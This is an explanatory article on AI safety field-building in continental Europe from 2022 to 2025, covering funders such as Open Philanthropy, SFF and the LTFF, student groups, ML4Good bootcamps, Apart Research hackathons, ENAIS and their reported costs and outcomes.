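# AI safety field-building in continental Europe, 2022 to 2025

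## What field-building is, and who paid for it on the continent

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, including the loss of human control over them. Field-building means increasing the number and skill of people in a field and strengthening the institutions that employ them, rather than doing the research itself. Field-builders teach courses, rent offices or raise money for salaries. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, argues that one good hour of this work can enable many hours of direct work. Most of the case for field-building depends on this multiplier effect, which is hard to measure.

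Between 2022 and 2025 people in Paris, Zurich, Amsterdam, Prague, Berlin and other continental cities set up student groups, training camps, research programmes, shared offices and policy centres for this purpose. Many of the early organisers and funders came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. The organisers also wrote most of what is known about the results. The main projects appeared in roughly this order:

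- 2022: EffiSciences, a French non-profit, began work in the universities of Paris; the Alignment in Complex Systems research group (ACS) formed in Prague; the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI) paid students for a summer of research; the Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam raised money to inform the public; the EU Tech Policy Fellowship raised money for about ten trainees.
- 2023: a group in Lausanne ran a Swiss copy of ML4Good, the EffiSciences bootcamp; organisers in Germany prepared another; the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS) launched to connect the scattered groups.
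- 2024: CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, opened in Paris.
- 2025: ML4Good, by then an organisation of its own, secured money for two years of camps.

### From first contact to a job

Organisers pictured a newcomer's path as a series of steps. *Introducing EffiSciences AI Safety Unit* (Dana, Ségerie and Berthet, June 2023) called its version ExTRA, for exposure, technical upskilling, research and alignment. A student first heard a talk or joined a hackathon, a short event in which teams produce a small software or research project. Then came a course, often AI Safety Fundamentals (AISF), a weekly reading and discussion course that local groups ran in small cohorts from a published curriculum. The student then got practical training at a bootcamp, a full-time residential course of about eight to ten days. After that the student was supposed to try a research project under a mentor, perhaps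 on a paid fellowship lasting some weeks, and finally to find a job or a doctoral place.

EffiSciences counted 700 students reached in its first year and 30 who were turning their careers towards AI safety research or field-building. Its organisers had expected only a few to do so. They advised others to "optimize for a very small number of people", because internships and doctoral places were so scarce that only exceptionally able or motivated students would get one.

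The weak point was the step from training to research. Many of the people EffiSciences had trained could not find a first internship, and Dana and colleagues described the existing routes as clogged. Their accredited seminar drew strong students from some of the best French programmes, but many of them wanted an internship in France and found none in AI safety. EffiSciences responded by planning its own internships.

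### Why organisers thought the continent neglected

EffiSciences believed that France and other European countries had a lot of "neglected potential", since most of their best students had not yet heard about the most dangerous AI risks. This judgement came from local experience rather than a survey, but they had some grounds for it. Three leading French programmes had let them teach the subject for credit, and the level of the foreign applicants to their next bootcamps impressed them.

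EffiSciences' own experience complicates the claim that ignorance was the main obstacle, though. If it had been, talks should have been largely enough, but EffiSciences found that talks to students did not work very well without one-to-one contact afterwards. The seminar students had heard the arguments at length and still had nowhere to pursue the work. Talent may have been plentiful, but the continent visibly lacked employers and mentors.

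Most of those were in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. SERI MATS, the best-known programme for pairing junior researchers with mentors, put its participants in a shared office in Berkeley. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) recalled in *April 2023*, a report on the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, that when SERI MATS began there were very few ways for a junior researcher to try the work. Many of these were informal arrangements that started with a cold email or a meeting at a conference. A student in Lausanne or Prague can send a cold email as easily as anyone else, but is much less likely to meet a possible mentor by chance.

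Distance also created administrative work. *Announcing the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS)* (2023) described isolated communities that knew little about one another. It offered to help researchers find funding and an employer of record, a company that formally employs someone on another organisation's behalf and handles payroll and tax. The network was still a board of temporary volunteers, who told people interested in its future paid posts that funding might take months and that they should not quit their jobs yet.

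Brussels was an odd case. It had many policy employers, including think tanks working on AI safety, but Gergő pointed out in *Help us seed AI Safety Brussels* that it had no established group with paid staff to bring people together or reach students and professionals.

### The funders an applicant met

The largest funder was Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. It draws most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. A member of its capacity-building team writes in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that the team exists roughly to increase the amount of talent working on catastrophic risks. Staff assess a proposal and recommend a grant. The published notes on its continental grants give the sum and the purpose but no reasoning, so later applicants can learn little from them about why the grants were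 made.

Open Philanthropy paid small sums for a first attempt and much larger ones once a programme had run a few times. EffiSciences received $9,600 when Open Philanthropy still described it as a university student group. ML4Good, which grew out of EffiSciences, received £114,504 in January 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *ML4Good* (2025), and then £709,496 over two years, for a total of £824,000. Good Ventures also lists the second grant.

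The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) awards grants in rounds, mainly using money from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian software entrepreneur. It takes advice from a regularly changing group of independent assessors, called "recommenders". Each recommender estimates how much good a further dollar would do at each applicant, and Tallinn states how far to defer to each recommender. Software combines these numbers into a list of awards, which Tallinn can adjust. The method favours applicants that one recommender is keen on over those that everybody mildly likes.

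The 2025 award to ACS in Prague shows how much this can matter. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $706,000 for the group, of which $689,000 came from the three recommenders of one track and $17,000 from the six recommenders of the main track. Of the total, $306,000 was a matching pledge of $1.50 for each dollar from outside, so ACS had to raise $204,000 elsewhere by 31 December 2025 to claim all of it. The other $400,000 did not depend on matching. The money passed through Epistea, a Czech association that acted as fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is a registered organisation that receives and administers money for a project that has no legal form of its own.

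Individuals seeking a first small grant usually applied to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which pooled donations. One manager examined each application and its budget, then the fund's chair and the director of its parent organisation, EA Funds, reviewed the size of the grant. A common rule of thumb set personal stipends at 70% of what the applicant could earn in industry. Bergal and colleagues reported that the fund paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023, an average of about $37,000 each. It accepted 37.4% of all applications, or half of those it did not reject at first sight, and the median response time was 29 days.

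That fund no longer exists. One of its managers explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that other grantmakers now served the same applicants, that the managers had other work they thought more valuable, and that unusual grants, such as those to individuals, had created legal risk for the charity that housed the fund. The fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, launched in August 2026. It accepts applications at any time, and EA Funds says its grants are typically $10,000 to $150,000.

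One of the two funding routes on Manifund, a funding website, is regranting, in which Manifund gives a budget to someone who knows the field and lets them choose how to spend it. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 such grants by 22 regrantors, totaling $5.1 million. Most of the 146 grants in the latest yearly cycle were for $10,000 or less. Regrantors often publish a paragraph explaining their reasons, and one enthusiastic regrantor can be enough to get a project funded. Apart Research, whose hackathons EffiSciences had hosted in Paris, appealed for help when its funding was about to end in June 2025. Four regrantors gave it a total of $115,000, including $100,000 from Richard Ngo.

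The other route is a public appeal, which has its own problems. CeSIA had already raised $150,000 when it posted one. A would-be donor complained on Manifund that they had missed the chance to give because the minimum was high, the deadline was short and the appeal was hard to find.

Donation platforms such as Effektiv Spenden in Germany are one step further removed from applicants. They collect money from the public and pass it to charities and funds that they recommend. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* describes this process at a similar platform, where donors to the fund in effect gave to two expert funds, including the LTFF. A new group would normally have approached the expert fund rather than the platform.

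The table sets out the main grants to continental projects. The LTFF figures come from the report by Bergal and colleagues.

| Funder | Recipient and purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | EffiSciences, student programmes | $9,600 |
| Open Philanthropy | EA Germany, bootcamp, 2023 | €37,098 |
| Open Philanthropy | EA Germany, bootcamp, 2024 | €53,000 |
| Open Philanthropy | CHERI, summer fellowship, two grants | $286,500 |
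| Open Philanthropy | Pivotal Research (formerly CHERI), fellowships | £686,000 |
| Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy | ML4Good, bootcamps, two grants, 2025 | £824,000 |
| LTFF | Human-Aligned AI Summer School, Prague, 2022 | $110,000 |
| LTFF | EU Tech Policy Fellowship, 2022 | $68,750 |
| LTFF | CHERI, student stipends, 2022 | $134,532 |
| LTFF | Groups at three Swedish universities, 2022 | $10,000 |
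| LTFF | Outreach and field-building in France, 2023 | $24,800 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | ACS, general support, 2022 | $425,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Existential Risk Observatory, general support, 2022 | $44,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | ACS, general support, 2025 | $400,000, plus up to $306,000 in matching |
| Manifund | Safe AI Germany, March 2026 | $5,000 |

### Dependence on a few donors

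These channels were less separate than they look. Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the LTFF's money in 2022, a share that Bergal and colleagues acknowledged and were trying to reduce. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists both Tallinn and Moskovitz as sources of grants in its 2026 round. Both men also funded Lightcone Commons, the new platform through which the LTFF's managers planned to spend much of their remaining balance. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest for applicants and donors, cautions that the same money can appear under more than one funder. A group with grants from three of these bodies might therefore have depended on only two donors' money.

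At the end of 2022, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) raised its standard for grants because less money was available overall for the kinds of projects it funded. Its managers' ratings imply that 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year would not have met the new standard. By July 2023, the managers had also put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of grants that met the new standard.

Specialist funders still had advantages. They understood the purpose of a ten-day alignment camp, answered within weeks, and were willing to pay students who had no track record. General-purpose foundations probably would not have done the same in 2022.

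The continent also received only a small share of these funders' money. The 2025 SFF awards to Czech, French, German, Dutch and Swiss charities total about $2 million out of $34.33 million, and some of those recipients did research or policy work, not field-building. Good Ventures' *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) lists a March 2025 grant of £1,268,000 to one London centre, one and a half times the total of ML4Good's two grants.

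European money did exist. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, reports in *Our funding* that its baseline costs are covered for its first five years and that its supporters include the Dreamery Foundation, which backs pro-European causes. No bootcamp had funding nearly that secure. Eighteen funders have pledged €10 million for work on AI, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*, but many of them come to the subject from social justice, democracy and human rights. Anyone seeking their money for a project on loss of human control would have to make the case in those terms.

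Public money was uncertain too. EffiSciences applied to Erasmus+, the EU's programme for education, training and youth, to fund a five-day biosecurity bootcamp modelled on ML4Good. The application failed, and the organisers did not say why, so it is weak evidence about other applicants' chances. They had €5,000 of their own, enough for lodging, insurance and food, and got about €1,000 more from Manifund. The camp took place in March 2025 with 14 participants and cost about €430 per person.

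The organisers first reported that the extra €1,000 had paid for eight people to travel. In an October 2025 addendum, which they said should take precedence, they wrote instead that without the money they would have lacked half the food budget and would probably have shrunk or cancelled the camp.

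## Starting local groups and linking them together

A local group costs very little to start. Lucie Philippon and a friend began an AI safety meetup in Berlin in 2022 and met in a shared office that the charity Effektiv Spenden ran, as Philippon recalled in a comment under Schulze's *Teamwork*. A few PhD students started a group in Amsterdam a year later. At this stage organisers need free time more than money, and many of the failures described below happened because organisers no longer had the time.

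### Running a first course

Most groups began by copying a reading course. EA Cambridge, an effective altruism group in England, ran an early version online in the summer of 2021 with 168 participants and 28 facilitators. For seven weeks after an introduction to machine learning, participants read for about two hours a week and discussed the reading for an hour and a half in groups of about five. They could then spend four more weeks on an optional project. A local organiser copying the course needs a published reading list, a room or video link, and one volunteer for every six people or so.

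The main difficulty is keeping participants. AIS Collab Germany, which ran mostly online groups, published unusually detailed figures. In winter 2023 it had 118 applicants, of whom 63 came to at least one session and 30 finished. In summer 2024 the numbers were 83, 60 and 38. Attendance in the winter course fell from about 90% at the start to about 40% by week eight. When AI Safety Collab, the international version, recruited local organisers for 2025, it advertised a completion rate of 63%, which matches 38 out of 60. The rate among everyone accepted that summer was 46%.

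The German organisers estimated that their courses took nine or ten hours of work per person who finished, or up to 300 hours for a course with 30 finishers. The benefits are less clear. About a quarter of survey respondents in both courses reported an interest in an AI safety career, but only about 18 people answered the winter survey and about eight the summer one, so the summer figure represents about two people. The organisers called the results indicative and wanted a follow-up survey after three months. They also recommended compulsory exercises and, having accepted 82 of the 83 people who applied in summer, better screening of applicants.

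### What EffiSciences tried

EffiSciences, founded in January 2022, tested several alternatives to the reading course in its first year and a half. By June 2023 it had about 20 volunteers and four employees, who also worked on biological risks and climate change. Dana and colleagues published results for each format, including the ones that disappointed them. Leaving aside its bootcamp, ML4Good, and the hackathons it hosted for Apart Research, they were:

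| Format | Students reached | Reported result | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks | 250 | About 10 still in contact | Not given |
| Turing Seminar, 3 courses | 40 | 5 looking for further training, 2 due to teach the course | Not given |
| One-day trainings, 3 events | 45 | Not given | About €100 for food per event |
| Own hackathons, 2 events | 150 | 3 highly involved | About €12,000 in all |
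| Lovelace study groups, 4 groups | 20 | Little progress | Not given |

These results are hard to compare. Someone "still in contact" may have done nothing beyond joining a mailing list, while "highly involved" meant working on the problem in some way, which could include writing blog posts or leading discussion groups. To address this, EffiSciences used a single measure, the counterfactual full-time equivalent, which was its own estimate of how much full-time work people would do in the coming months because of a programme. Across all its activities, it counted 43 highly engaged people, equivalent to 23 full-time staff by this measure. The tally included a separate line for the founders and volunteers of the AI safety unit, so some of the people counted as results were the organisers.

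Talks did badly, which the organisers attributed to the lack of a fast feedback loop. They still thought talks could help them become known at a school before proposing something bigger there. Separate talks for researchers, with speakers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, brought senior academics together and led to collaborations.

EffiSciences ran its first hackathon in October 2022 with the Paris programming school 42, on how to keep a system reliable when it receives data unlike the data it was trained on. The second ran remotely for two months with the Collège de France and counted towards a course. The organisers judged that they had spent too much time and money on the hackathons, which cost about €4,000 for each highly involved student. Participants had spent their hours on PyTorch, a programming library, when the organisers wanted them to think about why advanced AI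 might be dangerous, so the organisers wrote that they would hold a "thinkathon" next time.

The one-day training, by contrast, compressed the Turing Seminar into a day of talks and exercises with less of the technical material, and the food bill was trivial. EffiSciences liked it as a way to filter bootcamp applicants and planned to hold more, but published no count of what the 45 students did afterwards. It may well be the best value in the table, though in 2023 the case for it rested mostly on the organisers' optimism.

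### Getting into the university

The Turing Seminar was an accredited course of ten two-hour sessions. Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and others taught it on the MVA master's, a leading French programme in AI, and at two of the country's *écoles normales supérieures*, Ulm and Paris-Saclay. It began with what current systems could do, then covered how they might cause harm, and ended with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Only five of the 40 students were looking to train further, which the organisers attributed partly to the lack of AI safety internships in France.

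EffiSciences kept the seminar anyway. Its organisers argued that teaching a course at these institutions strengthened their credibility, made later collaboration with the universities easier and proved that parts of the subject were scientifically mature enough to teach. Their argument is plausible, but the organisers of almost any disappointing programme can say it built credibility, and EffiSciences also credited its hackathons with making the group known. The better argument is that the seminar could continue with teachers drawn from its own students. Two of them were going to teach it the following year, which is rare in a student group, and the slides already existed.

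Getting AI safety taught at universities seems to have been easier than organisers expected. EffiSciences advised groups with a capable teacher to send a couple of emails to universities and see what happened. In Amsterdam, the PhD student Leonard Bereska, a co-founder of AI Safety Amsterdam, personally asked lecturers whether they could include the subject in their courses. Bereska was "pleasantly surprised by how open lecturers were" (Stoop, 2024, *Initiative for safe Artificial Intelligence at UvA marks 1 year anniversary*). However, both groups had people who could speak to academics as near-colleagues, and groups that lecturers turned away are less likely to have written about it.

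### After the course

EffiSciences' clearest failure came from trying to do without mentors. In November 2022 it set up the Lovelace programme, in which four groups of five students were to work on AI safety projects and discuss them weekly. Most of the students had already been to a bootcamp, so motivation should not have been a problem. The groups were meant to need less supervision because their members would hold one another to account.

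The remote groups struggled to agree on times and soon stopped meeting. Some participants lost motivation once they were on their own. All of them could ask EffiSciences for help, but they did not, perhaps because students who have fallen behind are reluctant to say so. Dana and colleagues recommended a minimum amount of reading or work each week and a mentor session at least every three weeks.

Their next attempt, the "Frid'AIs", required less of everyone. Each Friday people met at the École normale supérieure in Paris for a talk and a discussion, then worked alongside one another. Attendance grew from a couple of people to about 15 in two months. The meetings had a fixed time and place, and someone always came with something to say, but they did not solve the shortage of mentors.

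Dutch groups met the same problem on a national scale. HenningB and Herbert (2023), in *Dutch AI Safety Coordination Forum*, collected these totals from local organisers in November 2023:

| City | Completed an AISF course | Attended a hackathon |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 20 | 6 |
| Delft | 48 | 55 |
| Groningen | 40 | 7 |
| Tilburg | 19 | 6 |
| Utrecht | 35 | 0 |
| Total | 162 | 74 |

An online talk and discussion with OpenAI researchers, which Jelle Donders organised for audiences in four cities, drew more than 1,500 people, so lack of interest was not the constraint. But hardly anyone outside Delft had been to a hackathon, the most obvious next step, and nobody in Utrecht had. The figures do not show how many hackathon participants had also taken a course, so even Delft's 55 may not have moved on from a course to a hackathon.

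The forum that produced this count included representatives of the university groups, the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS), the Existential Risk Observatory and PauseAI. The main obstacles they found were that many of the groups relied on volunteers with little time, people who finished a course had nowhere to go next, and there were few senior people in universities or industry to guide them. The objectives members voted for were to try three activities for course graduates by mid-2024, to work out how to approach established academics, and to hold a national event for at least 200 people.

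Small working groups were supposed to carry this out. After the second meeting it was clear that members had no time for the groups, and the forum expected to stick to sharing information and discussing problems. In hindsight this was predictable, because the forum already knew the volunteers were overstretched when it asked them to fix that problem.

Bereska and the other PhD students founded AI Safety Amsterdam in September 2023, prompted by the rapid progress of language models. A year later, Stoop reported that the group had grown from a handful of researchers to 60 students and PhD students. Bereska attributed the growth to word of mouth and to courses that had begun to cover AI safety, and was surprised that so many members were students. The group offered students some help with research but had yet to start a proper mentoring programme, which the national forum had given as an example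 of what to try by mid-2024. It hoped to start one in the coming years.

In 2025 Dutch organisers and ENAIS looked for a paid director to run the national work. ENAIS's *AIS Netherlands is looking for a Founding Executive Director* named nine local groups that the director would support and proposed a full-time salary of €45,000 to €78,000, but the funding was not yet secured. The Dutch Network for AI Safety launched that year at an evening in Amsterdam. The course provider BlueDot Impact held its *AI Safety Meet-up Amsterdam* jointly with the new network and EA Netherlands, and the event had 37 registrations. It is unclear whether the network ever had a paid director. By 2026 Müller was directing Safe AI Netherlands, a national organisation with chapters in Amsterdam, Groningen and Utrecht. Its relationship to the earlier network is also unclear.

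### Lausanne, Zurich and Berlin

Student groups also have to survive their founders' graduation, and there is little record of whether they do. In Lausanne, participants from the first EffiSciences bootcamp founded Lausanne AI Alignment, a student group at the technical university EPFL. It ran its own bootcamp in February 2023 and planned another for that September. Open Philanthropy gave it $21,092 for a ten-day camp. The group also held the *AI safety Hackathon*, a 48-hour interpretability event at EPFL.

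Later activity in Lausanne appears under a different name, Safe AI Lausanne, which is part of the city's effective altruism association. It described itself as a young group, which suggests a new group more than a continuation of the earlier one, though the two may have shared members. Safe AI Lausanne's *AI Horizons*, a panel that included two EPFL professors, drew 72 people. A four-session course at EPFL in spring 2026, *AI Safety Fellowship*, had 16 participants. The organisers asked people to sign up only if they could attend at least three sessions, a sensible response to the kind of drop-out seen in Germany.

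Zurich's group seems to have lasted better, but its founders and founding date are unknown. The Zürich AI Alignment Group (ZAIA) offered an introductory course every semester, a seminar on recent papers and joint research projects. Its *AI Futures Unplugged*, an open discussion in summer 2025, attracted 57 people. Zurich AI Safety (ZAIS) later continued the series, so the group had probably changed its name.

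Zurich AI Safety's Paper Reading Group also gave course graduates something to move on to, and it recommended that newcomers first complete the local course or something similar. It drew 23 people when a co-author presented new work from Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, and 12 for a session on hidden signals in training data. The format needs little more than a room and a paper, and it comes close to what the Dutch forum wanted.

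By 2026, Zurich also had a coworking space for effective altruism and AI safety, where PEAKS's *Thursday Reading Circle* met. The city's first AI safety conference, in 2025, drew more than 200 participants and more than 20 organisations, according to Swiss AI Safety Days (2026). Participants rated it 4.6 out of 5, and 80% left with concrete next steps, but the organisers did not report how many had taken them.

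A stable venue helped Berlin's meetup continue after its first organisers were no longer involved. The venue, a shared office called Teamwork, opened in 2021 for people working in effective altruism, and Schulze described about 22 desks and free space for events. *Berlin AI Alignment Open Meetup October 2023* (GuyP and Milli | Martin, 2023) announced a short research talk there followed by open discussion, and 18 people said they would come. A year later, *Berlin AI Safety Meetup* (GuyP, 2024) announced much the same kind of evening.

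The community later organised as AI Safety Berlin, whose organisers included Allgaier, a former director of EA Germany. Its *AI Safety Meetup*, an open evening with a talk, drew 43 people. Eleven came to *AI Governance Berlin*, an invitation-only meeting for policy specialists. The organisers had already counted at least ten such specialists in the city, many of whom probably did not know one another. The group also rented desks at Machwerk, a commercial coworking space, and paid for visitors to use them on certain days. Nine people came to one of these days, *AI Safety Lunch + Coworking @ Machwerk*.

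The Berlin Hub, a much more ambitious project, never opened. Severin T. Seehrich and Laura Cerisier announced it in April 2022 as a hotel-sized building where people could live cheaply while learning to do AI safety research. They had €120,000 from a private donor and hoped to rent 15 to 25 bedrooms. Then the donor lost much of their money when cryptocurrency prices fell, and what remained would have covered only eight to ten bedrooms. Meanwhile another group house, Aurea, had grown out of a private flat and opened first. After the crypto exchange FTX collapsed later that year, the founders did not think more money for a large new project would be well spent, and they stopped.

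According to their post-mortem, they had written pages on how to keep a shared house healthy before they had anyone to live in it, and Seehrich had spent the first months of planning in England instead of getting to know people in Berlin. If they did it again, they would find a core group through short retreats, rent a flat together and expand from there, which would also spare them the work of setting up a German charity at the start.

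### ENAIS and the limits of volunteer coordination

ENAIS launched in April 2023 to connect groups like these. It began with a map of European researchers and groups and a members' database where people could look for collaborators in their own city. It later added a newsletter for organisers, and by late 2024 it was holding monthly 25-minute calls.

Volunteers can maintain a directory and run short calls, and both are useful because Dutch organisers had complained that groups did not share opportunities. But a directory does not provide students with supervision, and a 25-minute call leaves little time for anything beyond news. The Dutch forum had reached the same limit within two meetings. There is no published evidence of how many collaborations or jobs came from the directory or the calls.

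ENAIS achieved more once it could pay part-time salaries, which it had the money to do by November 2023. Its main programme became AI Safety Collab, which took over the administration of reading courses. In *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter*, Lili and Dennis (2025) explained that ENAIS handled applications, scheduling and facilitator training, while local organisers advertised the course and looked for facilitators. They estimated that the local work would take two to ten hours a week before the course and no more than three once it had begun. For an earlier round, ENAIS also asked organisers to speak individually with engaged participants afterwards, the step that EffiSciences had found missing from its talks.

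This allowed the course to grow quickly. AIS Collab Germany reported 236 people assigned to groups in spring 2025, about four times the number active the previous summer, although more of them came from London than from any other city. Facilitators remained unpaid, and ENAIS said it could not afford to pay them. Lili and Dennis reported a 54% completion rate for recent rounds and offered a shorter course for early 2026, with an orientation week and four weeks of discussion. Central administration had made the course easier to run, but people still dropped out, and there was also a shortage of mentors for those who had taken it.

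The attempt to start a group in Brussels needed a paid organiser as well as shared administration. Gergő hoped an organiser could introduce hundreds of professionals a year to AI safety through courses, which the city's senior specialists were too busy to run. Gergő also thought a badly run group could do more damage there than elsewhere because of the city's importance to AI policy, and asked people who considered the project harmful to get in touch. ENAIS's *Executive Director for AIS Brussels* described a role with a target salary of €80,000 to €120,000 before tax and programmes starting in early 2025. Funding was again not secured, and the organisers said they might just help the best candidate apply for it.

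ENAIS had much less money. In October 2025, *ENAIS is looking for an Executive Director (apply by 20th October)* (gergo, 2025) offered €25 to €40 an hour for 20 to 25 hours a week over six months, or €13,000 to €26,000 in total. The advertisement credited ENAIS with helping to start groups including AI Safety Dublin and the Dutch Network for AI Safety. It did not mention Brussels, where BlueDot Impact had held its own community gathering, *AI Safety Meet-Up Brussels*, with 33 people registered. The list of groups was not meant to be complete, but the attempt there had probably stalled.

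## Running bootcamps, hackathons and research programmes

The ML4Good bootcamp gave the best results of anything EffiSciences tried in its first year and a half, and it also spread furthest. It began in the French countryside in 2022, and in 2025 its staff planned twelve camps, some in Latin America and Asia.

### How an ML4Good camp works

Carolina Oliveira, then one of ML4Good's two full-time staff, described how the programme chose participants in a 2025 interview with Gaspar. Each regional camp drew about 130 to 150 applications. Staff read the forms without using AI, interviewed about 40 people and offered places to about 20. They had once relied on the form alone, but language models had made it easy to fake motivation in writing. The interview took about 15 minutes, and candidates' plans counted for more than their technical background.

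Accepted applicants agree to do 10 to 20 hours of preparation and to answer surveys afterwards. They don't sign a contract, since Oliveira thought one would only create more work. The camp is free, and in 2025 ML4Good paid up to €180 towards each person's travel.

The first French camps lasted ten days and had two teachers for 16 to 20 trainees. At the start, trainees had about seven hours of technical sessions a day, progressing from the basics of PyTorch to building a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models. In the evenings they heard summaries of the AISF readings and talks by researchers. Towards the end they spent more time on reading and small projects.

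By March 2024, when a camp took place in Britain, the programme formally included career planning. Participants had one-to-one conversations about their careers, and each had a partner to hold them to their plans. Most days ran from nine in the morning to nine at night, with breaks. Groups spent half a day reviewing research papers and a day and a half on a final project, and presented both. One participant wrote in *Experience Report—ML4Good AI Safety Bootcamp* that they enjoyed the camp but found the later sessions each day often less productive. Another thought the preparation had been too much for most of the group and saw many people struggle with imposter syndrome.

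Ten days is too short to train a researcher, and the organisers did not expect to do so. Dana and colleagues thought much of the value came from getting people started and showing them that they could do meaningful work within two years. For that reason, they had made the course a shorter version of MLAB, a much more expensive bootcamp. ML4Good has since shortened it again, to eight days.

### New countries and older participants

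EffiSciences offered organisers abroad its teachers, programming exercises and advice on logistics. By spring 2025, according to ML4Good (2025), camps had spread to Switzerland, Germany, the UK, Brazil, Colombia and Italy. Experienced teachers were harder to supply than the exercises. Oliveira said that two experienced assistants could support 20 participants but two new ones would struggle, so some camps had a co-teacher who was learning to lead a camp.

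The early camps recruited mainly students, but by 2025 ML4Good was also recruiting people with work experience. Its board expected advanced AI sooner than before and wanted participants who could contribute without going through several fellowships first. People with work experience were also easier to place in jobs outside academia. Good Ventures likewise describes ML4Good's two-year grant as support for early-career professionals. The change seems a sensible response to the shortage of first internships that EffiSciences had run into, though ML4Good has not published separate results for students and professionals.

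Professionals were harder to find. Oliveira called marketing "a huge pain point" because the team did not know where to look for motivated people outside its existing circles. By the following year, ML4Good (2026) wanted applicants who had already taken a first step, such as taking a course or attending a local group's events. These applicants are probably closer to getting a job, but more of them would have got one without the camp.

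ML4Good's first governance camp, planned for France from 17 to 27 July 2025, required no technical knowledge. Staff were still writing the curriculum when Oliveira described it. About 40% would come from the technical course, and the rest would include the history of the EU AI Act and workshops on communicating with lawmakers and the public. ML4Good hoped to attract think-tank staff, people with government experience and people with unusually wide networks. It was presumably satisfied with the result, since half of the four European camps it announced for late 2026 were on governance and strategy. *Experience Report*, written after a later camp in Lyon, recommends the camp to mid-career people but calls it too broad for anyone already set on alignment research.

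### What the money bought

The first two French camps had 36 participants and cost about €900 per participant, or €32,400 in all. Dana and colleagues counted 16 of the participants as highly involved afterwards, a cost of about €2,000 for each. They also estimated that the camps had produced 7.4 full-time equivalents of work that would not have happened otherwise, at about €4,400 each.

By 2025 the average camp cost about €30,000, or €1,500 a place. Staff were the largest expense, followed by the venue. One camp for 20 people had cost only €22,000. Another cost about €40,000 and was planned for 30 people, but only 26 came. If participants in 2025 did as well as the first 36, the cost would be about €3,400 per highly involved person and about €7,300 per full-time equivalent.

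The 7.4 was a forecast for the coming months only, which the organisers made at most about a year after the first camp. It could include someone who studied AI safety for half a year and then went into banking, so these very low prices are not the cost of producing a new full-time researcher. The organisers had also selected people for their motivation, so some would have entered the field anyway. EffiSciences tried to allow for this but had no comparison group to check its estimate against.

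The €900 may also leave out staff time. Oliveira guessed that camps had cost more when staff organised them one at a time. That is hard to reconcile with a figure of about €16,000 for each of the first two camps, unless much of the labour was free or counted elsewhere. The 2025 average may or may not include the two full-time salaries. Twelve camps at that average would cost €360,000, but Oliveira did not feel able to disclose the annual budget.

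There is little data on later outcomes. ML4Good names the UK AI Safety Institute, the European Commission, CeSIA and several other organisations where alumni have found roles, but does not say how many alumni found work in the field, though its surveys may have recorded this. ML4Good could also form a comparison group at little cost, since it interviews about 40 people for each camp and turns away about half. It could ask both groups what they were doing two years later. The groups would not be identical, because the interviewers pick the people they think most promising, but this would still be much better than asking only those who attended.

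### A weekend with Apart Research

Apart Research was founded in Copenhagen in 2022, according to Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research*, and works mainly online. Its basic event is a weekend hackathon open to anyone. According to *Demonstrate and evaluate risks from AI to society*, teams of up to five people at a hackathon on AI and democracy heard talks, discussed ideas with mentors and submitted a report, and a jury awarded prizes of up to $1,000.

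After the hackathon weekend, Apart Research selects the most promising teams for its Studio, where they spend four to six weeks turning their idea into a research proposal. Some then continue to a fellowship of four to six months. Apart designed the programme so that most people would leave early and its money would go to those who had already produced something. By November 2025, it had counted more than 5,000 participants at 45 hackathons, along with 485 reports, 105 fellows, 22 peer-reviewed papers and 30 placements at other organisations, or about one placement for every 170 participants.

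Some of the placements are convincing cases. Sami Jawhar, for example, joined METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, largely because of a hackathon project. Apart may have missed other placements, because it had kept little data on people at local sites. Organisers in Paris and elsewhere told it of several more career changes.

A hackathon for at least 300 people cost Apart Research about $12,500 in 2025, or roughly $40 per participant. Its first events cost more, with Open Philanthropy recommending $130,050 for four. The full cost of finding and training a researcher is much higher, because most of Apart's budget goes on staff. In its 2025 appeal, Apart reported raising about $680,000 in the previous twelve months and making 26 placements in two and a half years. Dividing the year's funding by about ten placements a year gives some $65,000 per placement. This overstates the cost,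 since the money also paid for research, but it is a better guide to the cost of a career change than the $40 spent per hackathon participant.

A local group that hosts a site pays only a small part of this cost. EffiSciences only booked a university room, and Apart paid for the food. AI Safety Colombia's *Running the Bogota hub* gives an itemised budget of about $3,430, or $104 per participant and $310 per finished report. Apart covered most of that, as well as the prizes and judging. The organisers worked unpaid.

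EffiSciences found that these weekend hackathons suited people who already knew the subject. Its own hackathons had been for beginners, but it had already trained most of the people it sent to Apart's. They won three prizes at four events, though none of the teams had published a paper by June 2023.

### Three months with AI Safety Camp

At AI Safety Camp, a research lead and a small team work on a project for about three months. Early editions included a camp in Prague, but the programme now runs online, so participants can keep a job or continue a degree. The ninth edition, in early 2024, had 130 participants on 26 projects, which AI Safety Camp described as ranging from interpretability to copyright litigation.

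Unlike the other programmes, AI Safety Camp has an impact assessment by another organisation, Arb Research, though Arb has ties to the camp. The camp commissioned Arb's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, and its own list of alumni includes two of Arb's founders. The assessment presents one of them, Gavin Leech, as a typical researcher produced by the camp. Arb did disclose the commission and Leech's position at Arb.

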